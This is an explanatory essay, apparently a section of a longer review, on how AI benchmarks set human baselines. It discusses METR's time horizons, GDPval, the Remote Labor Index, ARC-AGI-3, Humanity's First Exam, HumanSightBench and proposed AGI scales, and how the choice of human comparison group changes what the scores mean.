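*MMWorld* (2024), a test of video understanding, paid Mechanical Turk workers 20 cents per assignment and allowed them up to an hour. At that rate, anyone who cares about the money has a reason to finish in a minute or two. *MMWorld* also tested students from the researchers' campus, who didn't beat OpenAI's GPT-4V. The paper attributes this to the specialised knowledge the questions required. That is plausible, but showing it would require a comparison with well-paid specialists.

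Good pay and the right specialty don't guarantee a high score either. *DeepFact* (2026) had PhD-level experts check claims in AI-written reports on topics in which they had published. The experts chose the reports they felt most confident about and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests, yet they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The claims were complicated and the experts had limited time. This is awkward for evaluators, because experts like these often write the answer keys used to grade models.

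Time in a comparison can mean working time or computing time. In the FrontierMath contest, o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Contestants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and Epoch AI thinks people would have improved substantially with more time. *TasteVal* gave people and models the same computing time, but an expert typically worked for 67 hours, and an expert's attempt cost about $9,100 on average, including salary. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $280, so the model could make about thirty attempts for the price of one by an expert.

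People also need practice with the tools. The coding agent in *TasteVal* accepted only clearly specified experiments, and a monitor rejected about six of the experts' proposals per attempt and fewer than one of Opus 5.5's. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten, so they apparently learned which proposals would pass. Rejected proposals didn't use up computing time, and Jaffe and Sherburn don't think the rejections clearly disadvantaged people. Where mistakes with an unfamiliar interface do lower scores, an evaluator should let people practise first.

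Most of these studies also had to ban AI assistance to measure what people can do alone. But as more professionals use AI at work, that way of working is becoming less common.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how companies should report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, academia, AI companies and other organisations. It covers the quality of the reports rather than the tests, so a company could describe a bad baseline in full and still score well.

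For a human baseline, a report must at least give:

- the number of people and their qualifications, including the exact field of anyone it calls an expert
- a suitable summary of their scores
- the time they had and the tools they could use

For full marks, it must also say how the company recruited them, how it motivated them, how long they actually spent on a typical question and how uncertain the scores are. It must disclose any important difference between the human test and the AI test, such as people answering only the questions in their own field.

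McCaslin and colleagues warn that poor working conditions can lower the human score and make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose virologists with enough time and good pay would score 62% on a test of dangerous laboratory knowledge, but rushed and badly paid ones score 45%. A model that scores 50% would then be rated "above expert level" only because the company rushed and underpaid its experts. Conversely, if the company uses the best of ten virologists as its baseline, a model that knows more than most of them can look reassuringly weak.

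Some companies have no human baseline because of the cost, legal restrictions or the danger of the task. STREAM requires them to explain why and to offer another comparison, such as a threshold that outside experts have agreed on or the score of a more capable model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each new model only has to look similar to existing ones, the whole group can become dangerous without any single comparison showing the danger.

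## What happens when AI is compared with people doing paid work?

Most paid work has no answer key, unlike an exam, so somebody has to decide whether the result is worth paying for. A job can also take weeks, and the worker may already know the client or the code. Evaluators who compare AI with workers therefore have to choose a standard as well as a group of people. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. OpenAI's GDPval has professionals choose between a model's work and another professional's, and the Remote Labor Index measures how often a client would accept what an AI delivers. In autumn 2025, the best model came close to matching professionals on GDPval, while the best system on the Remote Labor Index did acceptable work on one project in forty.

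### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person takes about 3 seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names, and 56 minutes to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program to do it. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

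Skilled people first did the tasks against the clock. METR rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the rating is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Each model then tried each task about eight times. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The curve resembles the Rasch model, except that it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take, while the Rasch model estimates difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

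OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long, which would be 22 minutes for o3. This ratio implies a β of about 0.86. With those values, o3 should succeed at 89% of ten-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. From then until early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days.

A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success varies from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the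 rest.

Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a task will be for a model. The 50% horizon is also just one point on a fitted curve that gives the chance of success at every task length. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, the whole curve is a more complete summary.

### The people METR timed

METR's staff did the tasks that take less than a minute. For the longer tasks, METR hired contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It paid them bonuses for finishing and for beating other contractors' times, and recorded their screens. For most of the tasks, it threw out attempts in which the contractor had used a forbidden AI tool.

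On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR left the failures out of its time ratings. Kwa and colleagues thought many of these failures revealed little about the tasks. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to more profitable work. But leaving out people who quit probably makes the time ratings, and therefore the models' horizons, too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimates that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%.

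Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, with their failures included. It was about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. o3's horizon was already longer than the contractors'. Kwa and colleagues think the payment scheme made the human figure artificially low, and they don't use it as the standard for "human-level".

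Some of the times were estimated or assigned rather than measured. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time using trial runs by staff and the times for similar tasks. Another seven tasks, from a set called RE-Bench, all count as eight hours because contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could. A model succeeds at one of these if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The RE-Bench contractors could use AI tools, so this standard is probably somewhat higher than it would be if they had worked without them.

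These problems affect the length of the horizons much more than how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between two contractors would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger contractors, which could also bias the doubling time.

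### Contractors and maintainers

The contractors were good programmers, but they were new to the code. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues took real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the contractors' completion times with those of the maintainers, the people who look after the code.

| Problem | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
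| Fix a missing-file error | 5 | 81 | 16.2 |
| Correct a statistical procedure | 20 | 113 | 5.7 |
| Part of a two-part problem | 5 | 69 | 13.8 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 | 93 | 18.6 |

Contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The comparison covers only four problems in one repository, so the exact range isn't reliable, but the gap is too large to ignore. The smallest ratio may be too low, because the contractor who worked on the statistical procedure submitted a fix that the maintainers couldn't use without changes, and a usable one would have taken longer.

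Contractors lost time because they didn't know some of the tools and techniques the project used. The AI models usually had that knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of the code. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. For example, no model fully succeeded at adding the comments in about 30 attempts. That would be surprising for a five-minute task but much less so for a 90-minute one.

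A job that takes a maintainer one hour counts as a one-hour task if METR times the maintainer, but as a five- to eighteen-hour task if it times contractors. The formula for the horizon depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if contractors take k times as long as maintainers on every task, the horizon based on contractor times is also k times as long. The same model would therefore have a horizon of five hours in contractor time and between 17 minutes and an hour in maintainer time.

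Because horizons grow exponentially, the difference between one group of people and another can also be expressed as a delay. At one doubling every 207 days, a factor of 5 takes about 16 months to make up and a factor of 18 takes about 28 months. A forecast that AI will do "a week's work" by some date could therefore be off by one to two years or more if the forecaster means a contractor's week and the reader assumes an experienced employee's.

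METR now recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as tasks that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It designed most of them to need little background knowledge, so experienced staff would probably have a smaller advantage on them than on the repository problems. People in ordinary jobs, though, rely on such knowledge all the time.

This may help explain a large discrepancy that appeared in late 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google had reported for real work at the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies' horizons are measured in their own employees' time, familiarity with the work could account for a factor of 5 to 18. For OpenAI, that would leave a factor of about 2 to 7, which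 could come from messier tasks or from errors in the extrapolation. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use METR's horizons as a forecast for a particular office, but it isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly.

### Tasks too long to time

By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite contains few very long tasks and METR has more often guessed how long those take people.

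This is a ceiling effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and small changes in the fitted curve can move that estimate by days. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

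The 80% horizon doesn't avoid the problem. METR fits only one slope to each model's results, so results at one end of the curve affect its predictions at the other. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note that a model that improves on very hard tasks can have a shorter 80% horizon as a result. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, whether or not the model fails them.

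Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first. The human attempts in the original study totaled 2,529 hours. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of twenty month-long tasks (about 160 working hours each), it would have to pay for 9,600 hours, and many of the attempts would probably fail.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also adds open-ended tasks that a program can't score, including one in which models design a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers judge it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although models had gone in a year from "clearly below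 the bar" to "borderline above the bar" with the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5. For tasks like this, an experienced colleague's judgment of the work matters more than how long a person would need to do it.

### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) around that kind of judgement. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task came with a person's finished version, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Another professional from the same occupation then compared the model's version with the person's, without knowing which was which, and either picked the better one or called it a tie.

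In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI both runs the benchmark and sells the GPT models, but interpreting the percentage is the bigger difficulty.

A model that wins or ties more than half the time can still be worse than the professionals. Suppose it wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 45. It has won or tied 55%, but the professionals have won or tied 65%. With a score of 83% this doesn't matter, because the professionals won only 17% of the comparisons outright. Readers need to see wins and ties separately when scores are near 50%.

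The percentage also doesn't show how bad the losses are, which would matter a great deal to an employer. A model's brief that is slightly less elegant than the lawyer's counts as one loss, and so does a brief that cites a nonexistent case.

GDPval's tasks also come with instructions and the necessary files, whereas people at work often have to find out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context.

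### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An AI system got the same brief and files, and evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's to judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the job they had ordered.

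In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, did passing work on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Many of the other deliveries were incomplete, of poor quality, or in files that wouldn't open. Much stronger agents have come out since, so 2.5% is a poor guide to what AI could do on these projects at the end of 2026.

The stricter standard may not explain the whole difference between 47.6% and 2.5%, because the work was different too. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit language models. Remote Labor Index projects are longer, and many require video, sound or three-dimensional design. Measuring how much the standard matters would require applying both standards to the same work.

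Longer projects are harder to get accepted. Suppose a client orders a ten-scene animation and will reject it if any scene is unusable. A system that gets each scene right 90% of the time, independently, will deliver ten usable scenes only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Its average scene may be as good as a freelancer's, but a freelancer would normally watch the video before sending it and fix any bad scenes.

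### Experienced, median or acceptable

GDPval tests whether AI is as good as an experienced professional, and the Remote Labor Index tests whether its work is acceptable to a client. People often confuse both questions with whether AI is as good as the median worker.

Suppose a hospital needs consent forms translated into Korean, and reviewers score translations from 0 to 100. The median working translator averages 70, and translators with 14 years' experience average 85. A model averages 78, between the two, but one in ten of its forms contains an error that could mislead a patient about a risk. The hospital can't use the model's forms unless someone checks them, though it might accept a translator who averages 70 and writes clumsily but never gets a risk wrong. A restaurant could use any of them to translate its menu.

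None of these studies measures the median worker. METR's contractors mostly came from top universities, and GDPval's professionals had many years of experience. Finding the median would require giving the same tasks to a random sample of people in an occupation, including beginners and people who are bad at the job. A model that loses narrowly to GDPval's professionals may well be better than the median worker, but its win rate isn't enough to establish that.

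Of the three standards, the client's is the closest to what Glaser called criterion-referenced measurement. If the weakest translators leave the profession, the median rises and the model may drop below it, but the hospital's requirements stay the same. In practice, clients also judge work by what else they could get for the money. The Remote Labor Index evaluators had the freelancer's version in front of them, so they were partly comparing the AI's work with a person's.

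Employers may expect something different again. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of general capability. The result is useful to Epoch AI and other small research organisations, but it doesn't show how the same models would do against the standards of a call centre or a law firm.

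### Baselines from people who use AI

All these comparisons become harder to interpret when the people also use AI. *AppSci-Bench*, by Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), for example, tests whether a model can build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The builder must interview a simulated client, who starts with a vague request and gives details only when asked.

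Two people also did each of the seven tasks, with a flexible limit of four hours. Srivastava and colleagues let them use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. They then compared these results with the average of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 working alone:

| Agent to build | Two people with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.72 |
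| Summarising customer calls | 0.45 and 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.43 and 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 and 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about sales records | 0.51 and 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, the people scored 0.58 and the model 0.54. The model beat the better human attempt only on slides. But the people's scores include whatever Opus 4.8 did for them, so the comparison shows at most how much a person adds to Opus 4.8, not how people compare with AI. On three tasks, the average human attempt was worse than the model alone.

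Even that is uncertain with only two people per task. The people and Opus 4.8 also used different software, which could explain some of the difference between them. When Srivastava and colleagues moved a newer model, Opus 5, from their own software to Claude Code, its score on a stricter measure rose from 44.7% to 59.1% in one configuration and fell from 55.7% to 51.7% in another. The people's clearest advantage was in talking to the client. They uncovered 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, the best of the models.

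An assisted baseline also changes whenever the assistant does. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. If METR rated this task by assisted human time, it would be an eight-hour task with Opus 4.6 and a 4.4-hour task with Fable 5. A model's horizon could then get shorter without the model getting any worse, because the people in the baseline had a better assistant.

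Banning AI gives a more stable baseline, but evaluators then have to decide what to ban. A programmer's editor may suggest the next line of code, and a search engine may put an AI-written answer above its results. A professional who uses these tools every day will also be slower without them than someone who never had them. An unaided baseline can still show what people are able to do on their own. An employer choosing between a model working alone and an employee using the same model needs an assisted baseline, reported with the assistant's name and version.

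## Can tests that almost everyone passes replace age norms?

The best reason to use children's tests is that they can catch failures at very basic tasks. Some evaluators now look for these failures without age norms. They collect tasks that ordinary adults find easy and treat each one a system gets wrong as a gap in its basic abilities.

Tests that almost everyone passes can be used without claiming that a system is like a child of some age or assuming that abilities develop in a typical order. If a model can't count the coffee mugs in a picture, that is worth knowing no matter when children learn to do it.

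In return, the evaluator has to show that adults find the tasks easy. Three tests from 2026 set very different standards for this.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI series began in 2019 with puzzles by the researcher François Chollet. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with more complicated rules, and the average time people needed rose from about 30 seconds to about 300. The designers want every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 has not stayed hard for AI. The top competition score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

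*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test made up of 135 small games, released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, with no instructions and no stated goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on "core knowledge", such as that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. The term comes from research on infants, so the content is partly developmental even though the players were adults.

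The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco $115 to $140 for a 90-minute test session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, once each, and staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. François Chollet wrote at launch that many of the testers were unemployed or under-employed. The group isn't a representative sample of adults, but it is much closer to one than the graduate students who often serve as baselines.

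The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level, which is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end, and only ten of the games were finished by at least half their players. The private games, which the foundation uses for official scores, are harder for both people and AI.

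ARC-AGI-3 is not a test that almost everyone passes. More people might have passed if they had kept trying, since the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished, which gave them a reason to leave a hard game and try the next.

### The median of those who finished

Each level a model completes earns a score based on how many actions it took:

level score = (h / a)²

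Here a is the model's number of actions, not counting thinking, and h is the human reference. A model that takes twice as many actions as the reference gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The maximum score is 115% for a level and 100% for a whole game. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the human reference was originally the second-best of ten first-time players. By late April, soon after launch, ARC Prize had switched to the median player on each level and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. It explains that a lucky early choice could decide who came second, and that one poor level could lower the overall score of a player who had beaten the reference on every other level. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage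 point.

The "median" here covers only the people who finished the level. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 40, 50, 80 and 120 actions. ARC Prize uses the third of the four finishers, so the reference is 80 actions, the third-best result among the ten people who tried. If only two finish, the reference is the higher of their two action counts, which is the second-best result of the ten and the same reference the old rule gave. The change therefore makes the least difference on the levels that the fewest people finish, and these tend to be the late levels that count most.

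The foundation's table of levels completed also implies that the average score over the 25 public games would be at most about 64%, even if every player had matched the reference on every level they finished. The actual average is probably lower, because many finishers took more actions than the reference. A model that scored 64% on those games would do at least as well as the average player, but could still be reported as 36 points below "human".

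momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" basically p-hacking, meaning that the designers picked the measure that gave the result they wanted. I think that goes too far, because the foundation published its rules and the models of March 2026 would have done badly under any reasonable ones. But the rules do treat failure differently. When a model fails a level it scores zero, and when a person fails a level, that person drops out of the reference.

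### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another set-up. It used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, eight months after the test's launch.

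GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because the two set-ups let it retain different amounts of information. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning. I think that makes it the fairer comparison with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

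The official test also gave models each grid as text, while people saw a picture. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol pictures instead, its score on the public games rose from 13% to 47%. Some of the early gap between people and models therefore came from conditions that no human player faced.

The foundation was strict because software built around a model can contain its builders' knowledge of the games. One such program raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Preserving a model's own reasoning doesn't have this problem, because it adds nothing about the games.

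Counting only actions also favours models in one respect, because they can think for as long as someone will pay. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while a person's attempt cost the foundation less than $25 in fees.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, found the result impressive but didn't consider it proof of human-level general intelligence (Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). The foundation doesn't treat a pass as proof either. It says its target is the remaining gap between people and AI, and it expects to need new tests as models improve.

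### Right every time

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, has much simpler questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

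*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations within a question family. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, at 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

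Like Kosinski's eight-out-of-eight rule, this rule lowers the score of anyone who makes occasional errors. If a test-taker is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of four right answers in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%, and the chance of sixteen in a row is about 61%. A drop from 97% to 86% is therefore consistent with a small, steady error rate.

The headline results don't include a score for people under the same rule. Kelly and colleagues describe the questions as ones that a majority of people can complete, which is a far lower standard than being right every time. People also make mistakes on easy questions. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of careful looking, the best model scored 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. If errors were independent, a person with that average would get four in a row right about 85% of the time, almost the same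 as the five best models on Humanity's First Exam.

That calculation uses an error rate from a different and perhaps harder test, so it doesn't show that people and models are equally reliable. But it does mean we can't conclude that 86% is below human level. Similar evidence exists for questions of value, which have no right answer. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave consistent answers to reworded questions about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time.

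Applying the rule to people would take some care, because someone who sees the same question twice may repeat the first answer from memory, whereas a model starts afresh on each try. An evaluator could give people the four variations on different days, mixed in with other questions.

Kelly and colleagues have a good reason for their rule that doesn't depend on how well people perform. A company can't let a model run a process unattended if it sometimes misreads a sign, even if its employees misread signs equally often. On this reading, the consistency score is criterion-referenced, meaning that it measures the model against what the job requires. The failures are surprising because people find the questions easy, but people's performance plays no part in the score.

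### Checking people first

In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully that people can answer their questions. The test has 2,876 questions about pictures, on tasks such as reading odd lettering, tracing lines and counting. After one group wrote a question, three ordinary adults answered it independently, within 60 seconds and without seeing any model's answer. They could zoom in on the picture but not edit it. Su and colleagues accepted the question only if all three answered correctly and none found it ambiguous.

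When the three disagreed, the researchers looked for the cause. They rewrote or dropped questions with unclear wording or more than one plausible answer. If one person had made a mistake, the researchers could keep the question after another independent check. After these checks, they ran models on the questions and removed the ones that were too easy for the models.

This order matters because a model's wrong answer may mean only that the question is bad. If the researchers had started from model failures, they would have collected many ambiguous questions and might have been inclined to defend them.

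The unanimity rule is also much stricter than the one for ARC-AGI-3. The table shows how likely a task is to pass each rule the first time, depending on how many adults can do it:

| Adults who can do the task (%) | Passes "at least two of ten" (%) | Passes "three out of three" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 85 | 3 |
| 50 | 99 | 13 |
| 80 | over 99 | 51 |
| 95 | over 99 | 86 |

A game that nine in ten adults fail would still have about a one in four chance of counting as solvable by humans. The stricter rule is also imperfect, since a question that a fifth of adults get wrong passes about half the time. One published example asks how many rings in a picture are exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The answer is 106, so a person would have to count nearly two matching rings a second, while ignoring the others, to finish in 60 seconds.

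GPT-6 Astra did best on HumanSightBench with 65.6%, and no model got above 27.5% on counting. A model got credit for a question if any of its three tries was right, a much more lenient rule than in Humanity's First Exam. Su and colleagues give no overall human score to compare with the 65.6%, and, as with GPQA Diamond, we can't estimate one from the answers used to select the questions.

### Choosing the questions that models miss

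HumanSightBench and Humanity's First Exam both select questions partly by model failure, which can distort comparisons between models and people. Suppose a person and a model each answer 900 of 1,000 easy questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person will be right and the model wrong on about 90 questions. On a test made of those 90, the person scores 100% and the model 0%, although they did equally well on the full set. Another 90 questions would give the opposite result. People have blind spots too, so a test made only of optical illusions could wrongly suggest that they can't judge length.

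The example assumes that the model always misses the same questions. If its errors are random, selection does much less harm. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues kept an original question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Suppose all five models are right 97% of the time on every question. About 46% of questions would still produce at least one error in 20 tries (1 − 0.97²⁰), and the models would still score 97% on the questions that were kept. This mild filter may partly explain why the best models still score so high on a single try.

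Selection can also distort the ranking of models. A model used to choose the questions is then tested partly on its own mistakes, which can lower its rank against models with different weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues name their five models, so readers can account for this. Su and colleagues don't say which models they used or how many questions they removed, and they acknowledge the effect on their rankings is unknown.

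The designers have sensible reasons for choosing questions this way. Questions that every model answers correctly cost money to run and don't show differences between models. Su and colleagues want to find weaknesses that developers can train away, and Kelly and colleagues want users to know where models are unreliable. Software testers collect bugs for similar reasons, and nobody uses a list of bugs to estimate how often a program fails. Google DeepMind is still adding to its list through a three-week contest, launched with the exam, that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models fail, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

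A test selected like this can show that a weakness exists, but measuring its size requires the questions the designers threw away. GPT-6 Astra missed about 990 questions on HumanSightBench. If the screening removed 20,000 questions that the model would have answered correctly, the model fails on about 4% of the visual questions people find easy. If it removed only 500, the failure rate is about 29%.

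## Can one scale serve for every group of people?

HumanSightBench relies on three ordinary adults per question, GPQA on PhDs and METR on contractors, so a result on one can't be converted into a result on another. Since 2023 several teams have proposed common scales for many kinds of task. Each scale still needs a group of people to measure against, and the teams chose skilled adults, well-educated adults, adults who finished secondary school, or everyone alive.

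### Percentiles of skilled adults

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, Google DeepMind) proposes giving systems a grade instead of asking whether they are AGI. The grade depends on how well a system does tasks and how wide a range of tasks it does that well.

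| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all people |

"Skilled adults" are those who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The norm group therefore changes with every task, and this has a large effect on what a level means. Suppose a share s of all adults have a skill, and every one of them outscores everyone who lacks it. A system that outscores a share q of the skilled adults then outscores this share of all adults:

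1 − s(1 − q)

The same level can describe a fairly ordinary ability or a rare one, because it is set by comparison with only the people who have the skill. If 90% of a country's adults can read a newspaper, a Competent newspaper reader (q = 0.5) outscores 55% of all adults. If 1% can read Korean, a Competent reader of Korean outscores 99.5% of all adults. Leaving out people without the skill makes sense for an employer, who wouldn't hire them anyway.

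Raters can also easily slip from one comparison group to another. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well, and by the paper's own rule the comparison should be with people who can. A comparison with illustrators might have led to a lower grade.

A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks, or exactly how many, and they don't propose a benchmark. They put the language models of September 2023 at Level 1 overall, with Level 2 performance on short essays and simple code. No person would reach Level 2 as a general system, because nobody is as good as the median lawyer at law, the median chemist at chemistry and the median translator at Korean. A Level 2 general system, which they call "Competent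 AGI", would therefore have a much wider range of skills than any person, although the name suggests an average one.

### A checklist for a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single imaginary person as the standard, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides mental ability into ten areas, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from a century of statistical studies of test scores. Each area is worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

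The paper lists tasks, such as deciding whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme or recalling the gist of a story, and a grader judges whether the system can do them. GPT-5's 57% is the share of available points it earned. No well-educated adult took the test, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperformed 57% of adults. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different totals.

The paper also says that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which takes much more than a degree. A graduate who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a beat would lose points. The paper gives no scores for real people, so we can't tell how far GPT-5's 57 points fell below an ordinary graduate's score.

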